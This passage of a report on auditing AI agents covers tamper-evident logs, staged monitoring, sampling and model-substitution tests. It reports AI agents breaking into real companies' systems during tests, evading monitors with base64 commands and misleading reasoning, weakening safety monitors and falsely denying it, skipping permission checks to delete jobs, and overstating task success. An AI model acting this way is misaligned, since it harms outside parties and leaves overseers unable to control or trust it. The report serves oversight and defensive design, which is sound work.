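3. The customer and the regulator accept a root only if the witness has signed it.

The bank can no longer maintain both trees. Once an honest witness has signed the tree that includes the payment, it will refuse to sign the one that omits the payment, because the second tree does not extend the first. The witness receives only hashes, so the bank doesn't have to share its customers' data.

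A single witness might be dishonest or offline, so readers can require signatures from several. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for witness signatures, supports such a quorum. Its sample checkpoint is a few lines of text containing the log's name, size (20,852,163 entries) and root, followed by the signatures of the log and one witness.

A contributor to the mailing list for Sigsum, a logging system, pointed out that if two readers trust entirely different witnesses, the keeper can still show each reader a different tree without anyone noticing. Readers therefore need witnesses in common. Suppose the customer and the regulator use the same five witnesses and each require three signatures. Any two groups of three drawn from five share at least one member, so a split view requires at least one dishonest witness. If they require four signatures, the groups share at least three members, so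 at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest. But readers would then have to reject new roots whenever two witnesses were offline.

Developers have begun to apply this method to agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of each agent run in a Merkle tree and has independent witnesses sign its checkpoints. Similarly, a draft at the internet standards body IETF (2026) describes an operator keeping its own log and sending signed checkpoints to outside witnesses.

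### Events that nobody wrote down

Hashes, signatures and witnesses protect only the entries that exist. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent makes two approved payments and logs both. In the other, it also makes a third, unapproved payment, which it doesn't log. The agent's log is identical in both cases, including the hashes, so no method of checking that log can distinguish the two histories.

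In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a working harness, the program that runs an agent and writes its log, and made it falsify 28 records. In 14, it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The harness also kept a hash chain over its own record, and the chain passed verification all 28 times. A ledger kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsifications.

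Records can also have gaps when no one has tampered with the software. In the same study, an unmodified harness called SWE-agent dropped tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. It accepts only one tool call at a time, and when the model sent several together, it rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The resulting records still looked orderly and complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

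#### Numbering the events

Sequence numbers make some omissions visible. If the log of tool calls jumps from 1,204 to 1,206, an investigator knows an entry is missing. The agent must not assign the numbers itself, because it could skip an event and give 1,205 to the next one. Sardianos and colleagues use independent recorders to number events at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and handoffs of tasks to other agents.

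This method is weakest at the end of the log, where a missing entry leaves no gap until another entry follows. The recorder should therefore regularly write a "still running" entry with the current count. An action that passes through none of the five points never gets a number, so Sardianos and colleagues would have the deployer publish, before launch, a signed list of the channels it records and the ones it knows it doesn't. A court could then distinguish a record that has disappeared from one that the bank never promised to keep.

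#### Recording before acting

A stronger defence is an enforcement point, a gateway that records every outside action before allowing it. At the bank:

1. The agent asks the payment gateway to send €900.
2. The gateway gives the request the next number, writes the amount, recipient and approval to the log, and waits for confirmation that the log has stored them.
3. The gateway forwards the payment to the ledger.
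4. The gateway adds an entry with the result.

The order of these steps matters if the gateway crashes. If it crashes after step 2, the log contains a request with no result, and an investigator knows to check the ledger. If the gateway paid before writing the entry, a crash could leave a payment with no record.

The agent must also be unable to reach outside systems except through the gateway. The bank can ensure this by giving the ledger's credentials only to the gateway and blocking the agent's other network connections. In their later runs, Dai and colleagues confined each agent so that all its traffic passed through a recording program. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

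The gateway could also give the customer a signed receipt for every action. A customer who kept the receipt for the €40 refund could later demand the matching entry and its inclusion proof. If the bank failed to produce them, the receipt would be evidence against the bank. According to Valsorda, certificate logs give out a signed promise to add an entry, while readers of newer logs check the inclusion proof itself. A payment service could do the same and refuse to move money until it had checked the proof.

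#### Comparing with other people's records

The bank's administrators may control both the agent's log and the gateway's. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can defeat a dishonest record-keeper from inside a single organisation. The best available protection is to ensure that any false record would conflict with records that other organisations hold.

| Outside record | What it can expose | Its weakness |
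|---|---|---|
| The model supplier's bill or stored copies | Model calls missing from the log | A bill may give only totals, and the supplier may soon delete the text |
| The cloud host's network records | Connections that bypassed the gateway | Encryption usually hides the content |
| The recipient's bank statement | A payment missing from the log | It shows neither which agent paid nor why |

If the supplier bills the bank for 310,000 calls in a month and the log contains 309,200, the bank has 800 calls to explain. The comparison should run in both directions, because an event that appears only in the outside record suggests an omission from the log, and one that appears only in the log may have been made up.

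Dai and colleagues tested such comparisons by fixing the rules in advance and then comparing agents' records with the outside ledger. The comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An earlier test on five record formats caught 109 of 115 alterations. It wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when the rules excused only the harmless differences named beforehand, but only one after the researchers added more exemptions. The model supplier's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger byte for byte, which suggests that a supplier's records could expose an operator who rewrote the ledger.

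An attacker who knew the rules exploited the fact that the comparison checked only whether the model had written a sentence at some point, not where. All 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence in the wrong place went undetected. After a one-line fix, another 50 attempts failed. The tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and a bank's records would be longer and messier.

In another test, the harness changed failed results to passes before the model saw them, so the ledger of model traffic also recorded passes. Only a separate record of how each program had ended revealed the changes, and it did so in all 11 cases. At the bank, the central ledger would serve as that separate record.

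### What protection costs

The main drawback of recording before acting is delay. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured this delay with a prototype that checks a request against a policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt. A program can reply quickly if it leaves the log entry in memory, but a power cut would then erase it. To be sure the entry will survive, the program has to wait until the entry is written to disk.

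| When the caller gets an answer | Median wait | Slowest 1% wait at least | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the policy check, with no log entry | 0.001 ms | 0.003 ms | 1.7 million |
| After signing an entry that may still be in memory | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
| After the disk confirms the entry's content | 16 ms | 34 ms | 240 |
| After the disk also confirms the file's details | 16 ms | 30 ms | 244 |

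These figures come from one Apple computer handling four requests at a time. Handling more at once didn't raise the total, because each entry had to wait its turn to be numbered. With eight at a time, the median wait doubled to 32 milliseconds.

The bank could tolerate this slowdown. Its 2 million steps a day average 23 a second, about a tenth of what the prototype handled when it waited for the disk to confirm every entry. A customer would not notice an extra 16 milliseconds in a reply that takes several seconds. If busy periods exceeded 240 steps a second, the bank could wait for the disk only when money is about to move.

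The prototype's receipts show whether the disk had confirmed the entry, so nobody can later mistake a temporary record for a lasting one. If a write fails, the system stops instead of skipping a number in the sequence. A full disk could therefore halt the bank's payments, so the bank has to decide whether payments should stop or continue unrecorded when a write fails.

The prototype recovers quickly after a crash. It took 961 milliseconds to reopen, check and sort 100,000 records, and at that rate a day of the bank's records would take about 19 seconds. It discards a half-written final record but rejects the log if any complete record is damaged or a number is missing.

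Beshane rebuilt the system after the released prototype of an earlier version failed to reproduce its published performance. Beshane acknowledges that the new system cannot detect a split view without a witness. It also does not protect against someone who replaces the software, keys and logs together, or who restores an older but valid copy of the whole log.

Heavy load causes a different problem, because a logging system that can't keep up discards entries. Nitro's designers ran seven stress tests on a machine with 36 processor cores and compared the share of log data that each system lost:

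| System | Protection against tampering | Data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit | No | 0–5% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 10–52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2% |

The eAudit results show the danger of adding cryptography to an existing logger. Nitro did better because its designers planned the logging and cryptography together, and each processor core protects its own entries without waiting for the others. The designers also staged two known attacks on the log, 20 times each. Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the entries the attacker had not touched.

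At Nitro's worst loss rate, 2.17%, the bank would lose records of more than 40,000 steps a day, though its agent would produce far less traffic than the stress tests did. A faster variant discards repeated events before protecting them, but Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version for financial systems. Because Nitro is only software, it can't stop an intruder from wiping the disk, so the bank still needs copies on another machine.

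### When an unaltered record is not enough

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that even if the bank's log is complete and unaltered, it may not establish the fact a court needs. To answer a yes-or-no question about particular events, the log must also show which legal category each event belongs to and how the events relate to each other.

Janssen gives the example of two agents at one firm. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A log shows that the first read a document and the second sent a message, both with permission. The legal question is whether the message used information from the document, and the log doesn't show that, however securely it is signed.

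The same test can be applied to the €900 payment:

| Question | What the intact log shows | What else the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer agree to the payment? | A request for a €40 refund, then a €900 payment | A link from the payment to the message that authorised it, and the rule for what counts as agreement |
| Was the employee entitled to approve it? | A name and a time | The employee's approval limit at that moment, and whether anyone had withdrawn it |
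| Could the employee have stopped it? | The request appeared two seconds before the approval | Whether the screen offered a way to refuse, and how long the payment would have waited |
| Did the invoice lead the agent to pay? | The agent opened the invoice before requesting the payment | The source of the amount and account number in the request |

The customer's agreement matters most, because EU law generally requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. The log can prove that a message existed and that a payment followed, but the bank would need to show that the two were connected. A stored credential in which the customer approved €900 to that recipient would be strong evidence. If the bank finds only the request for a €40 refund, the complete log supports the customer's case.

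Delegated credentials also help verify the employee's authority, as long as the bank keeps a history of limits and withdrawals. But no log can fully settle the question. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission, but not whether someone validly granted the underlying legal authority. For example, the employee's manager might have set a €1,000 limit in the software without having the power to do so under the bank's rules.

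The invoice is the hardest case. If the stranger's account number appeared only there, the invoice is the likely source, but the log can't show what happened inside the model. Sardianos and colleagues suggest replaying a recorded run many times without the suspected cause, using stored tool results so that no real money moves. If the agent requested the payment in 19 of 20 replays with the invoice and in none without it, a court would have much better evidence than the order of events alone.

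Janssen's criterion sets only a minimum, since a record can meet it and still be false or incomplete. The argument is close to a truism, because nobody can use a record to answer a question that depends on information the record lacks. The argument's practical value depends on how often real logs omit that information. Janssen plans to test this by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different records: a plain action log, a log that also traces where information came from, and a record that includes legal categories as well. He has not yet published results. Janssen accepts that the criterion is false or trivial if the panel with the plain log does as well as the panel with the fullest record.

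## Reading the records, live and afterwards

Someone also has to read the log, and the bank's agent runs 10,000 times a day. If a person took ten minutes to read the record of each run, the bank would need more than 200 full-time readers. Software therefore does most of the reading, and people see only the cases it passes on.

### The stages of a monitoring system

Large monitoring systems usually work in stages, and each stage reads fewer runs more carefully than the one before. The bank's system might have handled the €900 payment like this:

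1. **A cheap filter checks everything.** It can be a fixed rule or a classifier, a small model that sorts text or actions into categories such as harmless and suspicious. The bank's filter flags any payment to an account number that the customer never typed.
2. **A larger model reads what the filter flagged.** It has the whole transcript, in which the customer asks only for a €40 refund and the account number comes from an attached invoice. It rates the case as serious.
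3. **A person reviews the serious cases.** The reviewer checks the ledger, phones the customer and decides whether the payment was wrong.
4. **The bank responds.** It stops or recalls the payment, suspends the agent's right to prepare new ones, and looks for other customers who received the same invoice.

The filter should miss as few harmful runs as possible, so its designers accept many false alarms. The later stages remove those, but they can also discard real cases. If the filter, the model and the reviewer each catch 90% of the harmful runs that reach them, together they catch only 73%.

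A success rate for one stage can therefore mislead. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, raises this problem about figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags simulated attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person.

A later stage normally receives only the activity that the filter flagged. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that its cheapest filter did not flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. This sample catches a few of the missed cases and lets the company estimate how many more there are.

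### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

A live monitor evaluates an action before the agent takes it. Offline monitoring reads the record afterwards, which may be minutes or months later.

| | Live blocking | Review within minutes | Review days or months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the agent | Every checked action waits for a verdict | None | None |
| Result of a false alarm | A legitimate action fails | Someone reads a harmless run | Someone reads a harmless run |
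| What it can prevent | The action itself | The next steps of an attack | A repeat |
| What it tends to miss | Harm spread over many innocent-looking actions | Harm done in the first minutes | Anything whose records no longer exist |

An instant transfer in euros arrives within ten seconds, so a warning one minute after the €900 payment would come too late to stop it. Reviewing a wrong answer about opening hours can wait until morning. The bank therefore has good reason to use live blocking for irreversible actions and to review the rest later.

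Live blocking everywhere would be expensive. Developers charge for models by the token, a fragment of text about four characters long. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read the bank's daily 10 gigabytes of text once for about $2,500. A live monitor that reread the whole conversation before each step would process a terabyte and cost about $250,000, although reusing earlier computation can greatly reduce that. If a cheap filter passed on only 2% of the text, reading that share once would cost $50.

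False alarms are also more disruptive when the monitor can block. If it wrongly stops one step in a thousand, a run of 200 steps has about an 18% chance of at least one wrong stop, and the bank would interrupt some 1,800 runs a day.

Designers can let an agent continue after a block. In auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, a classifier blocks a single action and gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else. After three blocks in a row, the tool asks the user. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter classifier, built for the company's riskiest tests, that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

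Later review has more context than live monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, describes the company's move towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because an attack can consist of requests that each look harmless. Anthropic caught several attacks from hijacked customer accounts only by comparing many requests over time.

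### Four break-ins in Anthropic's transcripts

In the first half of 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems four times during tests. Anthropic had full transcripts of all four, but did not know about any of the break-ins until late July.

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test and reached Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that this prompted Anthropic to start checking its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and that it stopped running them the same day. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, it had found that in six of the runs a model had broken into outside systems, which belonged to three organisations in total.

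All of them were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, as is normal in tests of hacking ability.

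The table includes the fourth break-in, which the July review missed.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. One of the 15 systems that installed it leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database | PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour |
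| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the company was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine, collected passwords and read one person's data | The model used up its token allowance |

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet connection was open, and the two victims Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so its transcript had gone unread for about three months. Anthropic acknowledged that watching the logs live would have revealed the problem sooner. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

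Network logs might also have revealed the connection, since a sealed environment should produce no outside traffic. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reading them. Anthropic had not addressed that question in its reply to an earlier letter.

#### What the first search missed

Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts so that it could disclose quickly. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit evaluator investigating the incidents. According to Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026, the set included the fourth break-in, which happened in January.

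In that run, the model had accidentally made its practice target unreachable, which left the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other machines. The repeated attempts to quit were a warning sign that had nothing to do with hacking. A simple rule that alerts someone when an agent repeatedly tries to give up could have led a person to check the run.

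Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show how many incidents the search would miss. A search that catches only half of them would still find all four about once in 16 attempts. The searchers also knew what these four looked like, and a different kind of misconduct might leave no web address.

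A search on this scale can also create a lot of work for people. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, staff would have to read 9,200. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1,500 hours. Ten minutes is optimistic, since the runs with break-ins each contained 10 to 34 hours of the model's work.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that few other developers could afford such a search. It adds that companies are legally required to report incidents only once they know about them, so a company that doesn't look may have nothing to report.

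### Which monitors would have caught the break-ins

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors over the first three incidents to see what they would have done.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live classifiers against misuse for hacking | Block the run | Block the run | Block the run |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | Refuses 66% of actions | Refuses 55% | Refuses 7% |
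| Offline monitor | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% during the attack | Flags the incident after the model writes that it caused harm |

The misuse classifiers did best, but they would also have blocked the tests. They reacted to the opening instructions, which described an attack exercise. Even when Anthropic gave them only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. The classifiers are useful for stopping a customer who wants to hack someone, but in a test of hacking ability they can't separate the permitted attack from the real one.

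Auto mode had the opposite problem with the research model, because auto mode's instructions allowed normal capture-the-flag activity and this run looked like a normal exercise. The refusals would probably have helped with the other two models. When Anthropic replayed the runs with refusals in place, Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different action and was refused again.

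The live classifier that Anthropic built after the incidents reliably catches these behaviours. Anthropic designed it with sandbox escapes in mind, so this result is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of failure.

The offline monitor's failure with Mythos 5 is the most worrying result. The monitor, itself a Claude model, reads the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor on that basis treated the attack as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

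But removing the reasoning everywhere would make some harm harder to catch. The monitor caught the research model only because it had written in its reasoning about the harm it caused, which was hard to see from the actions alone. A deployer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and have someone review the runs where the verdicts differ. That would take roughly twice as much compute.

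### Written reasoning as evidence

Anthropic, like its monitor, relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In July, it reported that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged the mistake. It now describes the models' reasoning as biased towards continuing the task.

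To get better evidence, researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed what they saw. In Opus 4.7's case, they measured how often it went on to act against the real company:

| Change to the transcript | Runs with action against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business that had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
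| A firm instruction from the user forbidding access | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made little difference, but a clear notice that permission was lacking did. After the notice, most of the remaining activity was reading rather than changing or breaking into anything. This kind of replay is close to the method Sardianos and colleagues proposed for finding causes, and it tests an explanation in a way that rereading the transcript can't.

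Questioning the model gave less stable answers. Opus 4.7 answered yes in 75% of samples when asked whether it had authorisation, but when asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model acknowledged every time that the authorisation did not cover them.

Mythos 5's account was weaker still. Other copies of the model, given the individual tool results without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When researchers strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote more about possible harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs that some of its statements did not match its internal state, though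 Anthropic calls that evidence weak.

Training can also make reasoning less reliable. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide what leads to its actions. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded the reasoning.

### Gaps in coverage

Even a perfect monitor would probably have missed the break-ins at the time, because it would have read so few of the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period to mid-July, gives the coverage of the company's offline monitors. According to rud.is, the rates were:

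| Internal traffic | What the monitor read | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Instructions and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with tool use | Instructions and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Instructions and output | 0.02%, applied unevenly |

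The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic with 0.2% coverage. The chance of sampling any part of them depends on whether the monitor picks whole runs or individual actions. If it picks whole runs, the chance of including any of the seven runs with break-ins is about 1.4%. If it picks individual actions, it is more likely to sample part of a long attack. Opus 4.7's attack took about 150 actions in the run that Anthropic studied, so a 0.2% sample would include at least one of them about a quarter of the time. A reader who saw only one action might not recognise it as part of an attack. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents.

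Another incident in the report left no transcript because Anthropic neither logged nor monitored the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started helpers that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the deletion from the damage it caused. Anthropic believes the helper was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

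#### The classifier that was switched off

In the longest gap in the report, a classifier meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon never ran on conversations between Anthropic's models and the contractors who rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to the report's figures as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a less capable attacker.

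A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifier would have flagged, so reviewers received no flags and had no list to check afterwards. On average, about 400,000 exchanges a day passed without a flag. An alarm for an implausible lack of flags could have revealed the fault within days.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, which made a later check possible. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written, and the results narrowed as follows:

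| Group | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| Written by Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From contractors' deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 |
| Left for staff to read in full | 62 |

Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. The check could not undo any help a model had already given. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered failures of this kind had become more likely. It also raised the risk rating in its February report, which was published while the classifier was off, from "very low" to "low".

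The bank could easily make the same mistake. An engineer who turns off the €500 payment rule during maintenance may also turn off the logging that shows how often it would have applied. If blocking and recording had separate switches, the bank would at least have a list of payments to check.

### How much a sample can find

A small random sample is enough to find common faults. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers had models read 8,600 transcripts of real programming work, some of them from a public collection. In that collection, agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions, for instance by declaring unfinished work complete. Reading 165 random sessions from it would give a 95% chance of finding at least one such case.

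Rare faults are much harder to find. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 runs, the chance that a random run is free of it is 0.9999. The chance that 30,000 random runs are all free of it is 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5%. A reader therefore needs to check about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is 3 divided by the fault's frequency.

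| How often the fault occurs | Runs to read for a 95% chance | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% of runs | 165 | 28 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 23,500, the rate in Anthropic's July review | 70,000 | 11,700 hours |

These numbers hold only if the reader recognises the fault every time. If a monitor recognises it only half the time, the number of runs doubles.

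Even a clean sample can't rule out rare problems. If the bank reads 30,000 random runs and finds no unapproved payment, it can be fairly confident that they occur in fewer than 1 run in 10,000. At 10,000 runs a day, that could still mean almost one a day. For rare and serious harms, it makes more sense to check every payment with a simple rule and use the random sample to find what the rule misses.

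### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own employees use. The system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. After an agent had acted, a model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. A person reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

The monitor found agents working around restrictions. Some disguised commands in base64, which rewrites text as letters and digits, and this kept other monitors from recognising them. Some called other copies of themselves to do what they were not allowed to do, and others tried to upload files to the public internet. A few tried prompt injection on their users. Most of this looked like overeagerness to finish a task. OpenAI had found no case of sabotage or of an agent pursuing a hidden plan.

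That last finding depends on how well the monitor spots a hidden plan. OpenAI reported that its monitor caught everything employees had flagged on their own, as well as other cases. As *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out, this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. A monitor might also be lenient towards a copy of itself, so OpenAI has several models, including older ones, read each run.

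The remaining 0.1% came mainly from custom and local setups, where unusual instructions and permissions are more likely, so it was not a random sample either. Anthropic's deleted jobs came from a similar gap in coverage.

#### After the Hugging Face incident

The 99.9% figure covered only coding work. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company had no misbehaviour monitors running on the security test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had concentrated on monitoring their employees' agents and left a gap in monitoring the tests where they asked models to hack.

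By late October, OpenAI had extended its monitoring and added more stages:

1. Probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. They are cheap and deliberately oversensitive.
2. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full history, and can run code in isolation to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

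The comparison with network records helps with the problem that Mythos 5 exposed, because a network record shows a connection whatever the agent says about it. OpenAI skips the probes for its most advanced training runs and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and sends all of that traffic to the model reader. The reader checks after every turn, and the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward), all tests and all environments with tools.

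OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Like Anthropic's tests, the replay used an attack the designers already knew about.

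A real case in September is better evidence. During training, a model reached the internet by misusing DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, while training was still running. That was soon enough to interrupt the training run, but it would have been too late to stop a bank transfer. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened the barriers.

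The monitoring software also needs protection. Two OpenAI coding agents weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring software during routine programming tasks in early October, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*.

### When people dismiss real warnings

Every system described here eventually depends on a few people with limited time. Anthropic's offline monitors sent about 50 runs a week to its researchers for manual review. If nearly all the flags a reviewer sees are false, the reviewer comes to expect the next one to be false too, which security teams call alert fatigue.

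Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose one of the bank's 10,000 daily runs contains an unapproved payment. A monitor that catches every such payment but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs will flag one real case and about 100 false ones each day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the daily total to about 11, which one person can read carefully in a morning.

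Anthropic had this problem with the practice tasks it uses for training. Automated monitors flagged tasks that models could pass by cheating, and a person had to decide on each flag. By spring 2026, new tasks were arriving faster than the company could check them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. In April, Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and put those back only after fixing them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

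Outside testing can reveal weaknesses that a monitor's own operators overlook.

The bank can also require a record of each dismissed flag. The reviewer would note the evidence that ruled out harm, such as a message in which the customer named the recipient and the amount, and a colleague would recheck a random sample of dismissed cases. If a customer later complains about a flagged payment, the bank can find out who dismissed the flag and why.

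## Checking that the claimed system is the one that ran

A log can be complete and unaltered and still be wrong about which model answered. Suppose the bank buys access to its model from a host, a company that runs models on its own machines and sends back the replies. Tuesday's log lists "model X, version 3" because the host reported that name. If a cheaper model wrote the replies, the bank's tests of version 3 would do little to explain why the agent prepared the €900 payment.

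Hosts have a financial motive to substitute models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a host could bill for a large model but run a smaller one from the same family, or a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites field studies from 2026 that documented companies making deceptive claims about the models they sell access to.

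Honest mistakes can have the same effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) notes that at some hosts of the open model Kimi K2, the model's tool use was only 61–72% similar to a reference copy's. It also mentions a bug that for weeks kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely words.

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. The models also usually claimed another identity when given a hidden instruction to do so.

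### Testing from outside

The least demanding method is to send the same prompts to the host and to a trusted reference copy, and compare the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. If anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the bank could run the test like this:

1. Choose 25 prompts and have the host answer each one about ten times, with at most 50 tokens per answer.
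2. Collect the same number of answers from a reference copy on a machine the bank controls.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Add the average count for pairs of host answers to the average for pairs of reference answers, then subtract twice the average for mixed pairs.

The result measures the gap between the two sets. If all kinds of pairs match at 12 of 50 positions on average, the gap is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If mixed pairs match at only 10 positions, the gap is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. To check whether chance could explain a gap of 4, the bank shuffles the answers between the two sets 1,000 times and recalculates the gap each time. It flags the host if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a gap of 4 or more.

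In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across quantised and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision. In a separate comparison of 13 models, it always detected a swap except between models in the Llama family, where the rate fell to about 75% for some pairs.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than $1.

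A flag shows that the answers differ, but a hidden instruction, a software fault or an undisclosed setting could cause the difference as easily as another model could. The bank can also test a closed model, whose weights it can't download, by comparing today's answers with ones it saved earlier. That shows whether the service has changed, but not whether the host was serving the right model to begin with.

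#### Hosts that substitute only some answers

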